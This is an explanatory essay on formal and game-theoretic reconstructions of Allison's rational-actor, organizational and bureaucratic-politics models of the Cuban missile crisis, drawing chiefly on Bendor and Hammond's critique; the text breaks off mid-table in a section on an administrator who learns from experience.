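# Formal reconstructions of the organizational and bureaucratic-politics models of state decisions

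## The Cuban missile crisis and Allison's three models

People who write about war and diplomacy usually treat a state as one person who has goals, looks over the options and picks the best. In *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, the Harvard political scientist Graham Allison (1969) called this view Model I and compared it with two newer ones. Model II, the organizational-process model, explains a state's act as the output of large organizations following routines that they set up earlier. Model III, the governmental-politics model, which many writers call bureaucratic politics, explains it as the result of bargaining among officials. Allison applied all three models to the American blockade of Cuba in October 1962. He expanded the article into a book, *Essence of Decision*, in 1971.

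The book was taught and cited for many years. In *Rethinking Allison's Models* (1992), the political scientists Jonathan Bendor and Thomas Hammond counted 84 citations of the book or the article in 58 journals in 1990 alone. They had taught the book and admired it, but they concluded that some of its best-known claims are logically wrong and that others do not follow from its assumptions. Theirs is the leading formal reconstruction of Allison's work. They restated his verbal theory as explicit assumptions and then checked which of its claims follow.

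### October 1962

In the summer and autumn of 1962 the Soviet Union shipped large quantities of arms to Cuba, where Fidel Castro had ruled since 1959. CIA-backed exiles had tried and failed to overthrow him at the Bay of Pigs in April 1961. President Kennedy faced congressional elections in November, and Republicans were attacking him for doing nothing about Cuba. On 4 September he said publicly that there was no evidence of offensive ground-to-ground missiles on the island, and that the gravest issues would arise if there were. On 13 September he committed his government to act in that case. Six days later the heads of the American intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviet Union would not send such missiles.

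On 14 October a U-2, a high-altitude reconnaissance plane, photographed the launch sites. Kennedy learned of them on the morning of the 16th and convened about fifteen advisers, now known as ExCom (the Executive Committee of the National Security Council). For most of a week they argued over six options: do nothing, apply diplomatic pressure, approach Castro in secret, invade, bomb the missile sites, or blockade the island. Kennedy settled on the blockade around 20 October, though an essay in The New York Review of Books notes that by his own account he made the final decision only on the 21st.

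Kennedy announced the blockade on television on the evening of 22 October, calling it a "quarantine" because a blockade raises awkward questions in international law, and demanded that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, remove the missiles. On the 24th, Soviet cargo ships heading for the quarantine line stopped. On the 27th, a Soviet crew shot down a U-2 over Cuba. Khrushchev announced the next day that he would withdraw the missiles. In return, Kennedy publicly promised not to invade Cuba, and his brother Robert, the attorney general, had privately told the Soviet ambassador that American Jupiter missiles would leave Turkey.

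During the crisis, the United States had about 27,000 nuclear weapons and the Soviet Union about 3,000, according to the Stanford historian Barton Bernstein in *Reconsidering the Perilous Cuban Missile Crisis 50 Years Later*. Kennedy put the odds of disaster at between one in three and even. How well he and his advisers managed the crisis is contested. According to Morgan (2023), in *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60*, historians first saw it as an American victory won by brilliant crisis management, and now see it as a dangerous draw that owed a good deal to last-minute compromise and luck. Allison wrote near the beginning of that shift. His sources were the public record, the memoirs of Kennedy's aides and his own interviews with participants, so the American side of his story is far better documented than the Soviet side.

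### Three questions, three models

The 1971 book examines why the Soviet Union placed missiles in Cuba, why the United States responded with a blockade, and why the Soviet Union then withdrew the missiles.

A Model I analyst explains the Soviet placement of missiles in Cuba by assuming it was the best means to some goal and then inferring that goal. Allison's example comes from Arnold Horelick and Myron Rush, two analysts at the RAND Corporation. They argued that defending Cuba would have needed only a modest number of medium-range missiles, yet the Soviet Union sent a large force and added intermediate-range missiles, which were costlier and easier to spot. They concluded that the purpose must have been to reduce the American lead in strategic weapons. Allison weighed five possible goals in his book and reached the same conclusion.

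A Model II analyst asks why the deployment took the form it did. Soviet crews built the sites in their characteristic pattern, and the Model II explanation is that they always built missile sites that way, though Bendor and Hammond point out that there may also have been sound engineering reasons. A Model III analyst looks at the officials in Moscow and the separate problems that missiles in Cuba might have solved for each of them. The Model III answer has the least evidence behind it, and even the Model I answer remains open to dispute. Some historians have proposed that Khrushchev was really after West Berlin. Don Munton and David Welch call that the least plausible motive because no document or testimony supports it, but a review essay on H-Diplo quotes them in order to rebut them.

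Allison worked out his models in full on the blockade. His Model I account explains the choice by eliminating the other five of six options. Doing nothing would have let the Soviet Union double its missile capability against the United States and made Kennedy's warnings meaningless. Diplomacy would have dragged on while the missiles became operational. Approaching Castro would not have worked, since Soviet troops controlled the missiles. An invasion would have set American soldiers against some 20,000 Soviet ones. An air strike might not have destroyed every missile, would have killed Russians and would have looked like Pearl Harbor in reverse. The blockade was firm but not rash, left the next move to Khrushchev, and put any clash in the Caribbean, where the United States was strongest.

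The Model II account begins earlier, with the date the missiles were discovered. A CIA agent had seen the rear of a strategic missile on 12 September, but such reports normally took nine to twelve days to reach Washington. Refugee reports took about two weeks to process. On 4 October officials decided to send a U-2 over western Cuba, but the flight was delayed ten days, partly because the Air Force and the CIA disagreed over whose pilots should fly it. Kennedy thought he would probably have chosen less prudently if the pictures had come a week later.

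Routines also shaped the options. ExCom wanted a "surgical" strike on the missiles alone, but the Air Force worked from an existing plan for a much larger attack. Because American manuals classed the Soviet missiles as "mobile", its planners assumed that they had to bomb widely. In the second week, after Kennedy had chosen the blockade, a closer examination showed that a crew would need six days to move and reassemble a missile. Allison also suspected that the Navy had kept its blockade line far out at sea, as its own plan specified, after Kennedy ordered it closer to Cuba. He inferred this from where a destroyer's crew boarded one ship, and he admitted that his reconstruction was partly speculative.

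Model III shifts attention to individuals. Kennedy had staked his authority on the claim that there were no offensive missiles in Cuba, and his first reaction was anger at Khrushchev. "Last month I should have said we don't care," he told ExCom on 16 October, as quoted in Bernstein's anniversary article. Having said otherwise, he could hardly do nothing. He and most of his advisers at first preferred the air strike. Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, feared nuclear war and settled on the blockade as a fallback; Robert Kennedy opposed a surprise attack on moral grounds; Theodore Sorensen, the president's counsel, joined them. The president trusted these three men most and was less at ease with the strike's advocates, who included the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the CIA director. Allison attributes the choice of the blockade to a "fortuitous coincidence" of these factors and the mistaken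 estimate about the surgical strike.

The 1969 article does not apply the three models to the Soviet withdrawal, though its Model I account implies an explanation. The United States had overwhelming force in the Caribbean and a lead in nuclear weapons, so it could keep threatening to escalate, and at every step Khrushchev would have been better off retreating. An exercise at the end of the article, in which Allison asked when North Vietnam would surrender, suggests what the other two models would look for. Under Model I, a state surrenders when its costs exceed its benefits. Under Model II, it surrenders later, because leaders learn about costs from organizations that distort them, and its first overtures clash with what its own army is doing. Under Model III, it surrenders after power has moved from officials who tied their careers to the war to colleagues who already thought it futile.

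That last idea fits Moscow in 1962 poorly. Khrushchev sent the missiles and withdrew them, and he stayed in office for another two years. A defender could reply that influence shifted among the people around him, since Allison's wording allows for a "change of effective power within the central circle". Without a definition of effective power, it is hard to see what evidence would rule out such a shift.

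Much of the later argument concerns three short propositions from the article and the book. The first, from Model II, is that an organization's behaviour changes slowly, so the best forecast of what it will do next is what it is doing now. In Allison's notation, "the prediction of t + 1 is t". The second, from Model III, is "Where you stand depends on where you sit", meaning that an official's position in the government predicts the policy he will favour (Allison thought the political scientist Don K. Price had said it first). The third, also from Model III, is that government action is often a resultant, a term Allison borrowed from mechanics, where several forces on a body can combine to move it in a direction different from that of any single force. Similarly, officials pulling in different directions produce something "distinct from what anyone intended".

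### What a formal reconstruction does

All three propositions sound plausible, but a formal reconstruction requires more than plausibility. The theorist first lists assumptions about who acts, what each actor wants and knows, and how each chooses, then derives propositions from them by logic or mathematics, and only then compares the results with evidence. Allison acknowledged in a footnote that his paradigms did not specify concepts and relations tightly enough to yield propositions by deduction, although he thought that each of them could take a rigorous mathematical form.

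The 1971 book proposes that in a nuclear crisis the central decisions will come from an ad hoc group of the president, the heads of the main agencies and a few trusted individuals. ExCom fits this description very well. But Bendor and Hammond could find no way to derive the proposition from Model III's core idea that policy comes from bargaining, so testing the proposition neither supports nor undermines Model III.

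Formal derivation can also overturn a claim that looks safe. One of Allison's general propositions for Model I is that raising the cost of an option makes a state less likely to choose it. This is nearly a truism when the results depend only on the decision maker's own choice and chance. But a state in a crisis faces an opponent who is also choosing, so the right tool is game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose.

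Game theory's basic concept is the Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies, one for each player, from which no player gains by changing only its own. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, the only equilibrium is for both players to betray each other, although both would prefer mutual cooperation. A game can also have more than one equilibrium. In the game of chicken, each side either concedes or aggresses. With the payoffs that Bendor and Hammond use, each side gets 0 if both concede and −10 if both aggress; if only one aggresses, it gets 8 and the other gets −3. There are two equilibria in which one side aggresses and the other concedes, and the assumption that both are rational does not settle which side concedes.

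Chicken has a third equilibrium, in mixed strategies. A mixed strategy is a choice among actions with set probabilities, like a goalkeeper who dives left some of the time and right the rest. Each side here aggresses with probability 8/15, which leaves the other indifferent between its two actions, and both aggress in about 28 percent of plays. Suppose the collision becomes worse for player 1 alone, with a payoff of −20 instead of −10. In this equilibrium, player 1 still aggresses with probability 8/15, because that number depends only on player 2's payoffs, while player 2's probability of aggressing falls to 8/25. This contradicts both common sense and Allison's proposition, under which player 1 should become more cautious. Whether governments ever behave like this is an empirical question, and the other two equilibria remain possible, but the proposition does not follow from rationality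 once there is an opponent. Bendor and Hammond build a small game of missile placement and American inspection whose only equilibrium is in mixed strategies.

Game theory in this form assumes that players can calculate without limit. Allison drew on the organization theorists Herbert Simon and James March for Model II. They started from bounded rationality, the idea that people have limited attention, information and capacity to calculate, and so use shortcuts. The best-known shortcut is satisficing, which means searching through the options only until one is good enough.

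### Twelve kinds of model

Bendor and Hammond first asked what each of Allison's models assumes about four things: how many decision makers there are, whether they share the same goals if there are several, whether they are perfectly rational, and whether they have complete information.

By "incomplete information", Bendor and Hammond mean uncertainty about what has already happened, about what will follow from a move, or about both. Their example of uncertainty about the past is a radar operator who cannot tell a first strike from a flock of geese. Game theorists often use the phrase only for uncertainty about another player's preferences. Together, the criteria give twelve cells.

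| Decision makers | Perfectly rational, complete information | Perfectly rational, incomplete information | Imperfectly rational, complete information | Imperfectly rational, incomplete information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1a: Model I | 1b | 2a | 2b |
| Many, same goals | 3a | 3b | 4a | 4b: Model II at first sight |
| Many, conflicting goals | 5a | 5b: Model III at first sight | 6a | 6b: Models II and III on a closer reading |

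Model I is easy to classify. Allison defines its actor as a nation with one set of goals, one set of perceived options and a single estimate of the consequences of each option. He adds in a note that he states the model without probabilities, though a version with them would be simple to write. Model I therefore belongs in cell 1a, which has one rational actor who knows what each option will bring. That cell fits the crisis poorly, because a government in it is never surprised and the crisis began with a surprise.

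Model II belongs in 6b because Allison describes people with conflicting goals, which places it in the third row. He writes of parochial priorities, "imperialistic" organizations, conflicts that organizations only half resolve, and agencies that control a leader's choice by offering one real option between two extremes. Without this conflict, Model II would fit 4b, a team of people with limited minds who use simple rules in an uncertain world.

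Model III belongs in the third row, since bargaining presupposes that people want different things. It is harder to tell whether its officials are perfectly rational. They seem able to work out elaborate strategies for increasing their influence, which points to 5b. But they also misunderstand each other, run out of attention, raise issues too late and make what Allison calls foul-ups, which points to 6b. The political scientist Harrison Wagner pointed out in 1974 that a theory of bureaucratic bargaining could assume either fully rational officials or Simon's limited ones, and that Allison never said which he had in mind.

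So the two models, which were meant to be rivals, can end up in the same cell. That alone does not make them the same theory, because a cell is a broad class. Model II could describe people who follow rules and Model III people who strike deals, with the same number of actors, the same conflicts and the same limits on knowledge. Bendor and Hammond accept that a cell by itself predicts very little. They object that the assumptions Allison states do not separate the two models, so the difference has to lie in how officials' choices combine into policy, which he describes only vaguely.

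The case material has the same problem, because two of its episodes do not clearly support one model over the other. The ten-day quarrel between the Air Force and the CIA appears in the Model II account, although a quarrel over who controls the U-2 flights is bureaucratic politics in the ordinary sense. The mistaken estimate about the surgical strike appears in both the Model II and Model III accounts, first as the product of a planning routine and then as an argument used by the blockade's supporters.

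Allison then merged Models II and III into one bureaucratic-politics model in a 1972 paper with Morton Halperin. Bendor and Hammond thought this was probably a mistake, because combining two theories before specifying their assumptions can easily produce contradictions. They preferred to separate the models and saw particular promise in the cells where officials share the same goals. Even rational people with the same goals struggle to coordinate when each sees a different part of a confusing situation, and a model without conflicting goals would show how much of the trouble in a crisis comes from this difficulty alone.

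### The 1999 edition

Allison wrote the second edition of *Essence of Decision* (1999) with the historian Philip Zelikow, who had co-edited the transcripts of Kennedy's secret recordings of the ExCom meetings. The new edition retold the crisis with new material from Soviet and American archives and renamed Model II from organizational process to organizational behavior. According to a US Air Force summary, *Essence of Decision* still assesses three models, each in its own chapters, and keeps its central premise that the analyst's choice of lens shapes the questions and the conclusions.

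New archives can correct many facts in a book about 1962, including where the Navy put its ships and what Khrushchev wanted. They cannot settle whether its conclusions follow from its premises, which was the core of the 1992 critique. Renaming Model II also does not clarify whether its officials share goals. In *Understanding Decisionmaking, U.S. Foreign Policy, and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, Barton Bernstein (2000) called the book influential but judged that the revised edition neither explains the missile crisis nor resolves some of the first edition's conceptual problems.

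## The claim that a unitary rational state cannot explain the crisis

Many readers of *Essence of Decision* seem to conclude that a model of the state as one rational actor cannot explain the missile crisis, or explains it less well than Models II and III. Bendor and Hammond think this conclusion is unfounded. They argue that Allison did not test rational models of the crisis fairly, because he compared his two new models with a baseline so simple that it was almost certain to do worse.

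It is hard to tell how seriously Allison took Model I. He wanted its account of the crisis to be "a strong, typical explanation" of the kind other analysts gave, and he never described a well-developed version of the model. According to the political scientist Desmond Ball, he made clear at a Harvard seminar in 1972 that he favored Model III most. Bendor and Hammond nonetheless treat Model I as his own. This is a little harsh on Allison, who was mostly trying to expose what his colleagues already assumed. But anyone who claims that a rational state *cannot* explain the crisis has to beat the best rational model available, which may be much stronger than the typical one.

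### What Model I leaves out

Allison's Model I analyst usually looks for a single goal. Allison chose the strategic balance as the Soviet goal, partly because a different action would have served each of the other candidate goals better. But Bendor and Hammond remark that people with only one goal are usually called "monomaniacal", and rational choice theory does not limit an actor to one.

Eliminating goals one at a time can go wrong, as some invented scores show. Suppose the Soviet Union cares equally about the strategic balance and the defence of Cuba. Building more long-range missiles at home scores 9 on the balance and 0 on Cuba, sending ordinary troops to Cuba scores 0 and 9, and putting missiles in Cuba scores 7 and 6. Putting missiles in Cuba is the best choice overall, with a total of 13 against 9, but it is not the best choice for either goal. An analyst who considered the goals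 one at a time would therefore reject both as explanations. After the Bay of Pigs, Soviet leaders had reason to worry about Cuba, and they would presumably have been glad to see American prestige fall in Western Europe. Bendor and Hammond accept that the strategic balance may have mattered most, but they deny that Allison's argument makes the other goals irrelevant.

Model I also treats a decision as a single choice and leaves out what happens afterward, a limitation that Allison acknowledged and called "static selection". Yet Kennedy worried about his country's reputation for firmness, which could last for years. A model that includes such effects must specify how much a government values later benefits compared with immediate ones. Two governments with the same goals but different degrees of patience can choose differently.

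Model I's actor also faces no uncertainty. Bad weather could have spoiled an air strike, and a sensible planner allows for equipment failures (Bendor and Hammond cite the helicopters that failed during the American attempt to rescue hostages in Iran). Statisticians had worked out how a rational actor should handle such risks well before 1969, and Allison cited some of their books. He had a better excuse for leaving out uncertainty about the opponent's motives. The economist John Harsanyi published the basic theory of that kind of uncertainty in 1967 and 1968, but researchers on international conflict took it up only in the 1980s.

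The strangest omission from Allison's model of the rational state is the opponent. When he tells the story of the blockade, he discusses possible Soviet reactions at length, but the model he set out beforehand contains none. He wrote that decision theory and game theory both reduce the problem to a "simple matter" of picking the best of several options with given consequences. That is true for someone acting alone, but the consequences of Kennedy's options depended on how the Soviets would respond.

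### The inspection game

Bendor and Hammond's small game of missile placement and inspection shows what changes when an opponent responds. The United States chooses between intensive and casual inspection of Cuba, and the Soviet Union chooses whether to place missiles there. Neither sees the other's choice before making its own. The American payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Soviet Union places missiles | Soviet Union places none |
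|---|---|---|
| United States inspects intensively | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |
| United States inspects casually | −1, 1 | 2, 0 |

If the United States inspects intensively, the Soviet Union does better to place no missiles (1 rather than −1). If there are no missiles, the United States does better to inspect casually and save the cost of intensive inspection (2 rather than −1). If the United States inspects casually, the Soviet Union does better to place missiles (1 rather than 0). If there are missiles, the United States does better to inspect intensively (1 rather than −1). One side would always gain by switching, so no pair of definite choices is a Nash equilibrium, and the only equilibrium is in mixed strategies.

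Let *p* be the probability that the Soviet Union places missiles. Intensive inspection then gives the United States *p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1 on average, and casual inspection gives it −*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 − 3*p*. If either number were larger, the United States would always choose that kind of inspection, the Soviet Union would adjust, and the cycle would start again. The two numbers must therefore be equal in equilibrium, so *p* = 3/5. Now let *q* be the probability of intensive inspection. Placing missiles gives the Soviet Union −*q* + (1 − *q*) = 1 − 2*q* on average, and placing none gives it *q*. These must also be equal, so *q* = 1/3.

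One of these payoffs is uncertain. Bendor and Hammond's text compares 1 with 0 for the Soviet choice under casual inspection, but a scanned copy of their figure seems to show 2 instead of 1. With a 2, placing missiles gives the Soviet Union 2 − 3*q*, and *q* rises from 1/3 to 1/2. The probability of missiles stays at 3/5 because, as in chicken, each side's probability depends only on the other side's payoffs, and the American payoffs are the same in both versions.

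As in chicken, a harsher penalty for one side therefore changes the other side's behaviour. If the Soviet Union's payoff when intensive inspection catches it falls from −1 to −4, it still places missiles three times in five, but the United States cuts its intensive inspections to one time in six. Making missiles rarer requires a change in the United States' payoffs. If its payoff from missiles under casual inspection falls from −1 to −3, the probability that the Soviet Union places missiles, *p*, falls to 3/7.

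Both governments know all the payoffs, but they can still surprise each other. With the original payoffs, missiles under casual inspection is the most common of the four combinations, occurring in two out of five plays. So a surprise like the one in October 1962 is not evidence against rational-actor models in general.

All four combinations can occur, so no single event can refute the game either. The Soviet Union placed missiles, which had a probability of 3/5 in the game, while holding back had a probability of 2/5. Testing the game would require many similar episodes, to see whether the frequency of missile placement changed with American payoffs. The one episode that did happen therefore lends the game very little support.

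Bendor and Hammond add in a note that the mixing disappears if the players move in sequence. If the Soviet Union moves first and openly, it expects intensive inspection of any missiles, so it compares a payoff of −1 for placing them with 0 for not placing them, and places none. The Soviet Union did move first in 1962, but in secret, and an unobserved move is equivalent in game theory to a simultaneous one. The secrecy was imperfect, since agents and refugees were sending reports, so the real situation lay somewhere between the sequential and simultaneous versions.

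### Who gives way

The inspection game has only one equilibrium, whereas chicken has three. When a single decision maker has two options tied for best, it does not matter which one she picks, but in chicken each side cares a great deal about which equilibrium comes about, because it wins in one and loses in another. Bendor and Hammond think any of the four outcomes could plausibly occur. They cannot say whether this is a defect of game theory or a fact about such situations.

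Chicken also does not explain the compromise that ended the crisis well, because mutual concession is not an equilibrium in pure strategies. In the mixed equilibrium, both sides concede together about 22 percent of the time, but only because their independent random choices happen to coincide, which poorly describes the deal over Cuba and Turkey.

The economist Thomas Schelling thought that in a game of Chicken, the side that first commits itself to driving straight on will win. His example was Kennedy's television speech of 22 October, in which Kennedy promised a full retaliatory response against the Soviet Union if anyone fired a nuclear missile from Cuba at a country in the Western Hemisphere. A side can also win by raising the risk of a war that neither wants, which Schelling compared to two men fighting in a canoe. The political scientist Robert Powell later turned this idea into a game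 in which every escalation brings some chance of disaster that neither player controls. The game ends either in victory for one side or in disaster, so Zagare (2014), in *A Game-Theoretic History of the Cuban Missile Crisis*, concludes that a competition in risk-taking cannot account for a compromise.

Dixit, McAdams and Skeath (2019) keep Schelling's idea but draw a gloomier lesson from it. Brinkmanship requires a risk high enough to deter the opponent and low enough to be acceptable to oneself. In *We Haven’t Got But One More Day*, they model the 1962 crisis as a game of chicken that unfolds over time and argue that both sides lost control over that risk.

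Nigel Howard tried to derive the compromise from the game of chicken by letting each side base its choice on a prediction of what the other would do. The United States chooses between a blockade and an air strike, and the Soviet Union chooses whether to withdraw the missiles or keep them. The Soviet Union has four plans for responding to the American choice, and the United States has sixteen for responding to those plans. Compromise becomes stable if each side plans to cooperate only when the other will too, and makes this known. Harsanyi found a serious flaw in this solution. One American plan is never worse than any other and sometimes better, so a rational government should use it, but the best Soviet reply to it is to keep the missiles.

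Steven Brams, another game theorist, changed the payoffs and let the players move back and forth. In his analysis, compromise is the only outcome that neither side would want to leave if it looked ahead without limit. But Brams begins on 22 October, when the missiles were already on the island, so he does not explain why they were there.

### What Khrushchev learned

In a model of the whole crisis, the Soviet Union must be rational both when it sends the missiles and when it withdraws them. Uncertainty about the opponent makes this possible. Harrison Wagner, who had reviewed Allison's book in 1974, published such a model in 1989, with two unitary states that move in roughly the order in which events happened. He worked backwards from those events to find what must have been true for Khrushchev to send the missiles, for Kennedy to choose the blockade over something more violent, and for the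 two of them to strike their bargain. He concluded that Khrushchev could not have foreseen the ending, because Khrushchev would almost certainly have preferred never sending the missiles to that outcome.

This answers all three of the questions in Allison's book without looking inside either government. The weakness is that Wagner inferred the preferences from the acts they are supposed to explain, much as Allison's Model I analyst does. An act can also fit more than one preference. When Austria-Hungary avoided mediation over Serbia in July 1914, it may have wanted a continental war, or it may have believed that Russia would stay out.

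Frank Zagare and D. Marc Kilgour started from a general model, the Asymmetric Escalation Game, with preferences stated in advance. A Challenger either accepts the status quo or demands a change. The Defender can then concede, respond in kind or escalate. If the Defender escalates, the Challenger has to choose between losing and all-out war. If the Defender responds in kind, the Challenger can settle for a limited conflict or escalate, and if it escalates, the Defender has to choose between losing and all-out war. Each side knows its own preferences but has to guess the other's. In particular, the Challenger does not know whether the Defender is willing to respond in kind or to fight an all-out war.

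In Zagare's account of 1962, the Soviet Union is the Challenger, the missiles are the demand and the blockade is the response in kind. Khrushchev sends the missiles because he expects the United States to accept them. The blockade surprises him and makes him revise his beliefs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that he first saw a 70 percent chance that the United States would concede, a 25 percent chance that it would respond in kind and fight an all-out war if it had to, and a 5 percent chance that it would respond in kind but back down from such a war. The blockade rules out the first possibility, which raises the chance that the United States will fight to 25/30, or about 83 percent. At those odds, even a Challenger that would rather fight than back down prefers to settle.

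Khrushchev's remarks to the Presidium, the Soviet leadership, on 25 October are evidence for this change of mind. He said the Soviet Union might have to remove the missiles, because if it fired, the Americans would fire too. He suggested asking the Americans to promise not to attack Cuba in return.

Zagare applies the same game to two older crises. In 1908 and 1909, Russia conceded when Austria-Hungary annexed Bosnia, because it was too weak to resist and everyone knew it. In 1914, Russia responded to the attack on Serbia with a partial mobilization. The Austrian leaders were as surprised as Khrushchev would be, but they drew the opposite conclusion, that Russia would protest and then back down. If one swaps the 25 and the 5 in the example above, the chance that the Defender will fight is only one in six, and pressing on looks reasonable. The Austrians pressed on, but Russia did not back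 down. A merit of the model is that a single belief separates the Cuban crisis, which ended in a settlement, from the 1914 crisis, which ended in a world war.

Zagare's game always has another equilibrium, in which the Defender never resists, so he has to use the historical record to decide which equilibrium the players were in. The model explains Khrushchev's change of mind only by the American resistance, and Allison and Zelikow found little evidence of exactly why it happened. The game also stops at "limited conflict", so it does not cover the terms of the settlement, such as those on the missiles in Turkey.

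### Can a rational model fail?

A defender of Allison can reply that a unitary rational model of the crisis is too easy to build, because a theorist who knows how the crisis ended and is free to choose the players' preferences, beliefs and order of moves should be able to produce that ending. In *Rigor or Rigor Mortis?* (1999), the political scientist Stephen Walt made a broader version of this complaint about formal theory in security studies. He granted that formal work can expose errors, as when Powell proved that the more resolute state does not always prevail in a nuclear crisis. But he thought that the recent models contained few new ideas and that theorists had mostly not tested them carefully.

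Walt's sharpest example contrasts two models. In James Morrow's, crises and wars cannot arise without some uncertainty, while in Kilgour and Zagare's, deterrence can fail without any misperception. Walt concluded that "one can create a model to produce any particular conclusion that one might want". He also pointed to games with several equilibria, including Wagner's 1992 model of deterrence. In the equilibrium Wagner described, a strong defender always retaliates against the first challenge. The game theorist Barry O'Neill found another equilibrium in the same model, in which no defender retaliates at first and the challenger always tries again. Theorists can rule out some equilibria with a stricter definition of rational play, but the prediction may then depend on which definition they pick.

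Walt also objected that the players in these games revise their beliefs by Bayes's rule, while experiments show that people do not. This objection applies directly to the story about Khrushchev, because the five-in-six calculation above uses that rule. Walt nevertheless counted the theory of bureaucratic politics among the especially original ideas in social science, though he allowed that some of the theories on his list had later fallen from favour.

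Formal theorists answered Walt at once. Zagare and Slantchev, in *Game Theory and Other Modeling Approaches*, cite five replies from 1999, one of them by Zagare, and call Walt's fear that such models were taking over the field irrational. They argue more convincingly that formalizing an old idea shows which assumptions it needs and how easily it fails when they change. They therefore find the conflict between Morrow's result and Kilgour and Zagare's useful, because it prompts readers to look for the assumption that explains the difference. As an example of a new result, they cite Powell, who showed in 1996 that the likelihood of war may not depend on whether powers are equal or unequal, a question scholars had long disputed. In his model, war becomes likely when the division of benefits does not match the division of power. Zagare and Slantchev admit that nobody has yet fully tested such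 hypotheses, which concedes part of Walt's complaint.

The charge that rational models can fit anything is about half right for the missile crisis. Powell's game cannot end in a compromise, so the settlement of 1962 counts against it as an account of that crisis. Soviet records would count against Zagare's account if they showed that Khrushchev had expected a forceful American response all along, or that the blockade had no effect on him. But all these theorists knew how the crisis ended before they began. Allison's readers are wrong if they believe that a unitary rational state cannot explain the crisis. However, nobody has shown that such a state explains it better than organizations or bargaining officials do, and one crisis is probably too little evidence to settle that.

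A unitary model has the most difficulty explaining events that no leader chose. At the height of the crisis, an American U-2 strayed into Soviet airspace, and Kennedy reportedly remarked that there is always somebody "who doesn't get the word". Powell's game can include such accidents only as a chance of disaster that the theorist sets from outside the game. Katzenstein (2025), in *The Missiles of 1962*, accordingly treats the manipulation of risk by more or less rational leaders as only a first cut at the crisis. His second cut is organizational malfunction, which could have accidentally started a nuclear war at any of many levels of the two militaries. To estimate how likely that was, a theorist would have to know how the organizations behaved, which is the subject of Model II.

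## The claim that standard procedures make governments predictable

Model II implies that an organization's behaviour is easy to forecast. If officials with limited minds rely on simple rules, their organization should behave simply too, and what it does next should differ only slightly from what it does today. Allison wrote in the 1971 book that "simple-minded predictions work best."

Bendor and Hammond agree that officials follow rules and think the popular picture of a bureaucracy in a rut is far from completely wrong. But they dispute the inference that simple rules lead to simple behaviour, and they describe six ways in which such rules can produce complicated behaviour.

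An organization can be predictable in two senses. An unconditional prediction uses only what the organization did before, as in Allison's "the prediction of t + 1 is t". A conditional prediction uses the organization's rule and the situation in which it will apply that rule. For example, a fire brigade follows much the same procedure every day. Someone who knows the procedure and the address of today's fire can predict where the engines will go, but someone who knows only where they went yesterday cannot. March and Simon used the example of a fire alarm to warn that an organization's "program" need not be rigid.

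### Rules that respond to events

Bendor and Hammond's first counterexample is a rule whose inputs vary. Even when disaster relief follows a script in every detail, last month's relief work is a poor guide to this month's because the work depends on where the floods are.

Their more precise illustration is tit for tat, a strategy for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The player cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. The player therefore cooperates only once with an opponent who always betrays, but in every round with a friendly one. If an opponent betrays now and then and afterwards makes amends, the player retaliates and then returns to cooperation.

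Two players who both use tit for tat can still behave in complicated ways if they sometimes make mistakes. Suppose player 1 betrays by accident in one round. In the next round player 2 retaliates while player 1 cooperates, and in the round after that they swap roles. They keep alternating until one of them makes another mistake, which can either restore cooperation or leave both betraying each other. While they alternate, predicting that a player will repeat their last move is always wrong, but anyone who knows the rule and the previous round can predict every move correctly.

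Inputs usually change in a crisis, so this first counterexample is probably the most damaging to Allison's forecast in the cases he cared about. Predicting "the same as before" would also have led to the mistaken American intelligence estimate of September 1962. Someone who knew how Soviet crews usually built missile sites could have predicted what a site in Cuba would look like, but not whether Moscow would order one.

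### A rule that never settles down

The second counterexample needs no outside events at all. Some agencies seem to base each decision on the previous one, as when this year's budget starts from last year's. Mathematicians call a rule recursive if it works out each value from the one before. Bendor and Hammond take a recursive rule from chaos theory:

x(t + 1) = k · x(t) · (1 − x(t))

Here *x* is a number between 0 and 1, and *k* is a constant between 0 and 4. One could think of *x* as the share of an agency's inspectors assigned to one region, though Bendor and Hammond attach no such meaning to it. If *k* = 3.7 and *x* starts at 0.4, the next value is 3.7 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.888, and the one after that is 3.7 × 0.888 × 0.112 = 0.368. The table continues this run and adds a second one that starts at 0.41.

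| Step | Start at 0.40 | Start at 0.41 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.888 | 0.895 |
| 2 | 0.368 | 0.348 |
| 3 | 0.861 | 0.839 |
| 4 | 0.444 | 0.500 |
| 5 | 0.913 | 0.925 |
| 6 | 0.293 | 0.257 |
| 7 | 0.766 | 0.706 |
| 8 | 0.664 | 0.768 |
| 9 | 0.826 | 0.659 |
| 10 | 0.532 | 0.831 |

The numbers in the first run look random, although the rule is deterministic. Allison's forecast, that each value will equal the one before, does very badly. Its average error over the ten steps is about 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1.

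An observer who knows the rule and the current value can predict the next value without error. Longer forecasts are harder because small errors in measuring the current value grow. The two runs in the table stay fairly close for six or seven steps, but by the tenth they are unrelated. If the second run starts at 0.401 instead of 0.41, it stays within 0.06 of the first for ten steps, but by the fourteenth they are at 0.49 and 0.73. A more accurate measurement therefore extends the forecast by only a few steps.

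The rule's behaviour depends heavily on *k*. With *k* = 2 and the same start, it gives 0.48, then 0.4992, and then values ever closer to 0.5, which is the behaviour Allison described. With *k* = 3.2, it eventually alternates between about 0.51 and 0.80. Bendor and Hammond picked a value that gives chaos, and they do not claim that any real agency uses this rule. The example shows that knowing an agency follows a fixed rule based on its last decision is not enough to justify Allison's forecast.

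### An administrator who learns

A defender of Model II could reply that this kind of chaos requires a nonlinear rule, whereas real administrative rules are linear, meaning that equal changes in input produce equal changes in output. Bendor and Hammond answer that the linearity of real rules is an empirical hypothesis. Their third counterexample uses no nonlinear rules, though it involves chance.

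An administrator can choose between two options, *x* and *y*. Option *x* succeeds with probability *p* and option *y* with probability *q*, where *p* is larger. The administrator does not know these rates and learns from experience. Let *w* be the current probability of choosing *x*. When an option succeeds, the administrator becomes more likely to choose it again, by a fraction *a* of the remaining distance to certainty. When an option fails, its probability shrinks to a fraction *b* of what it was. Both *a* and *b* lie between 0 and 1. Each choice has one of four results:

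| Result | Probability | New value of *w* |
|---|---|---|
| *x* succeeds | *wp* | *w* + *a*(1 − *w*) |
| *x* fails | *w*(1 − *p*) | *bw* |
| *y* succeeds | (1 − *w*)*q* | *w* − *aw* |
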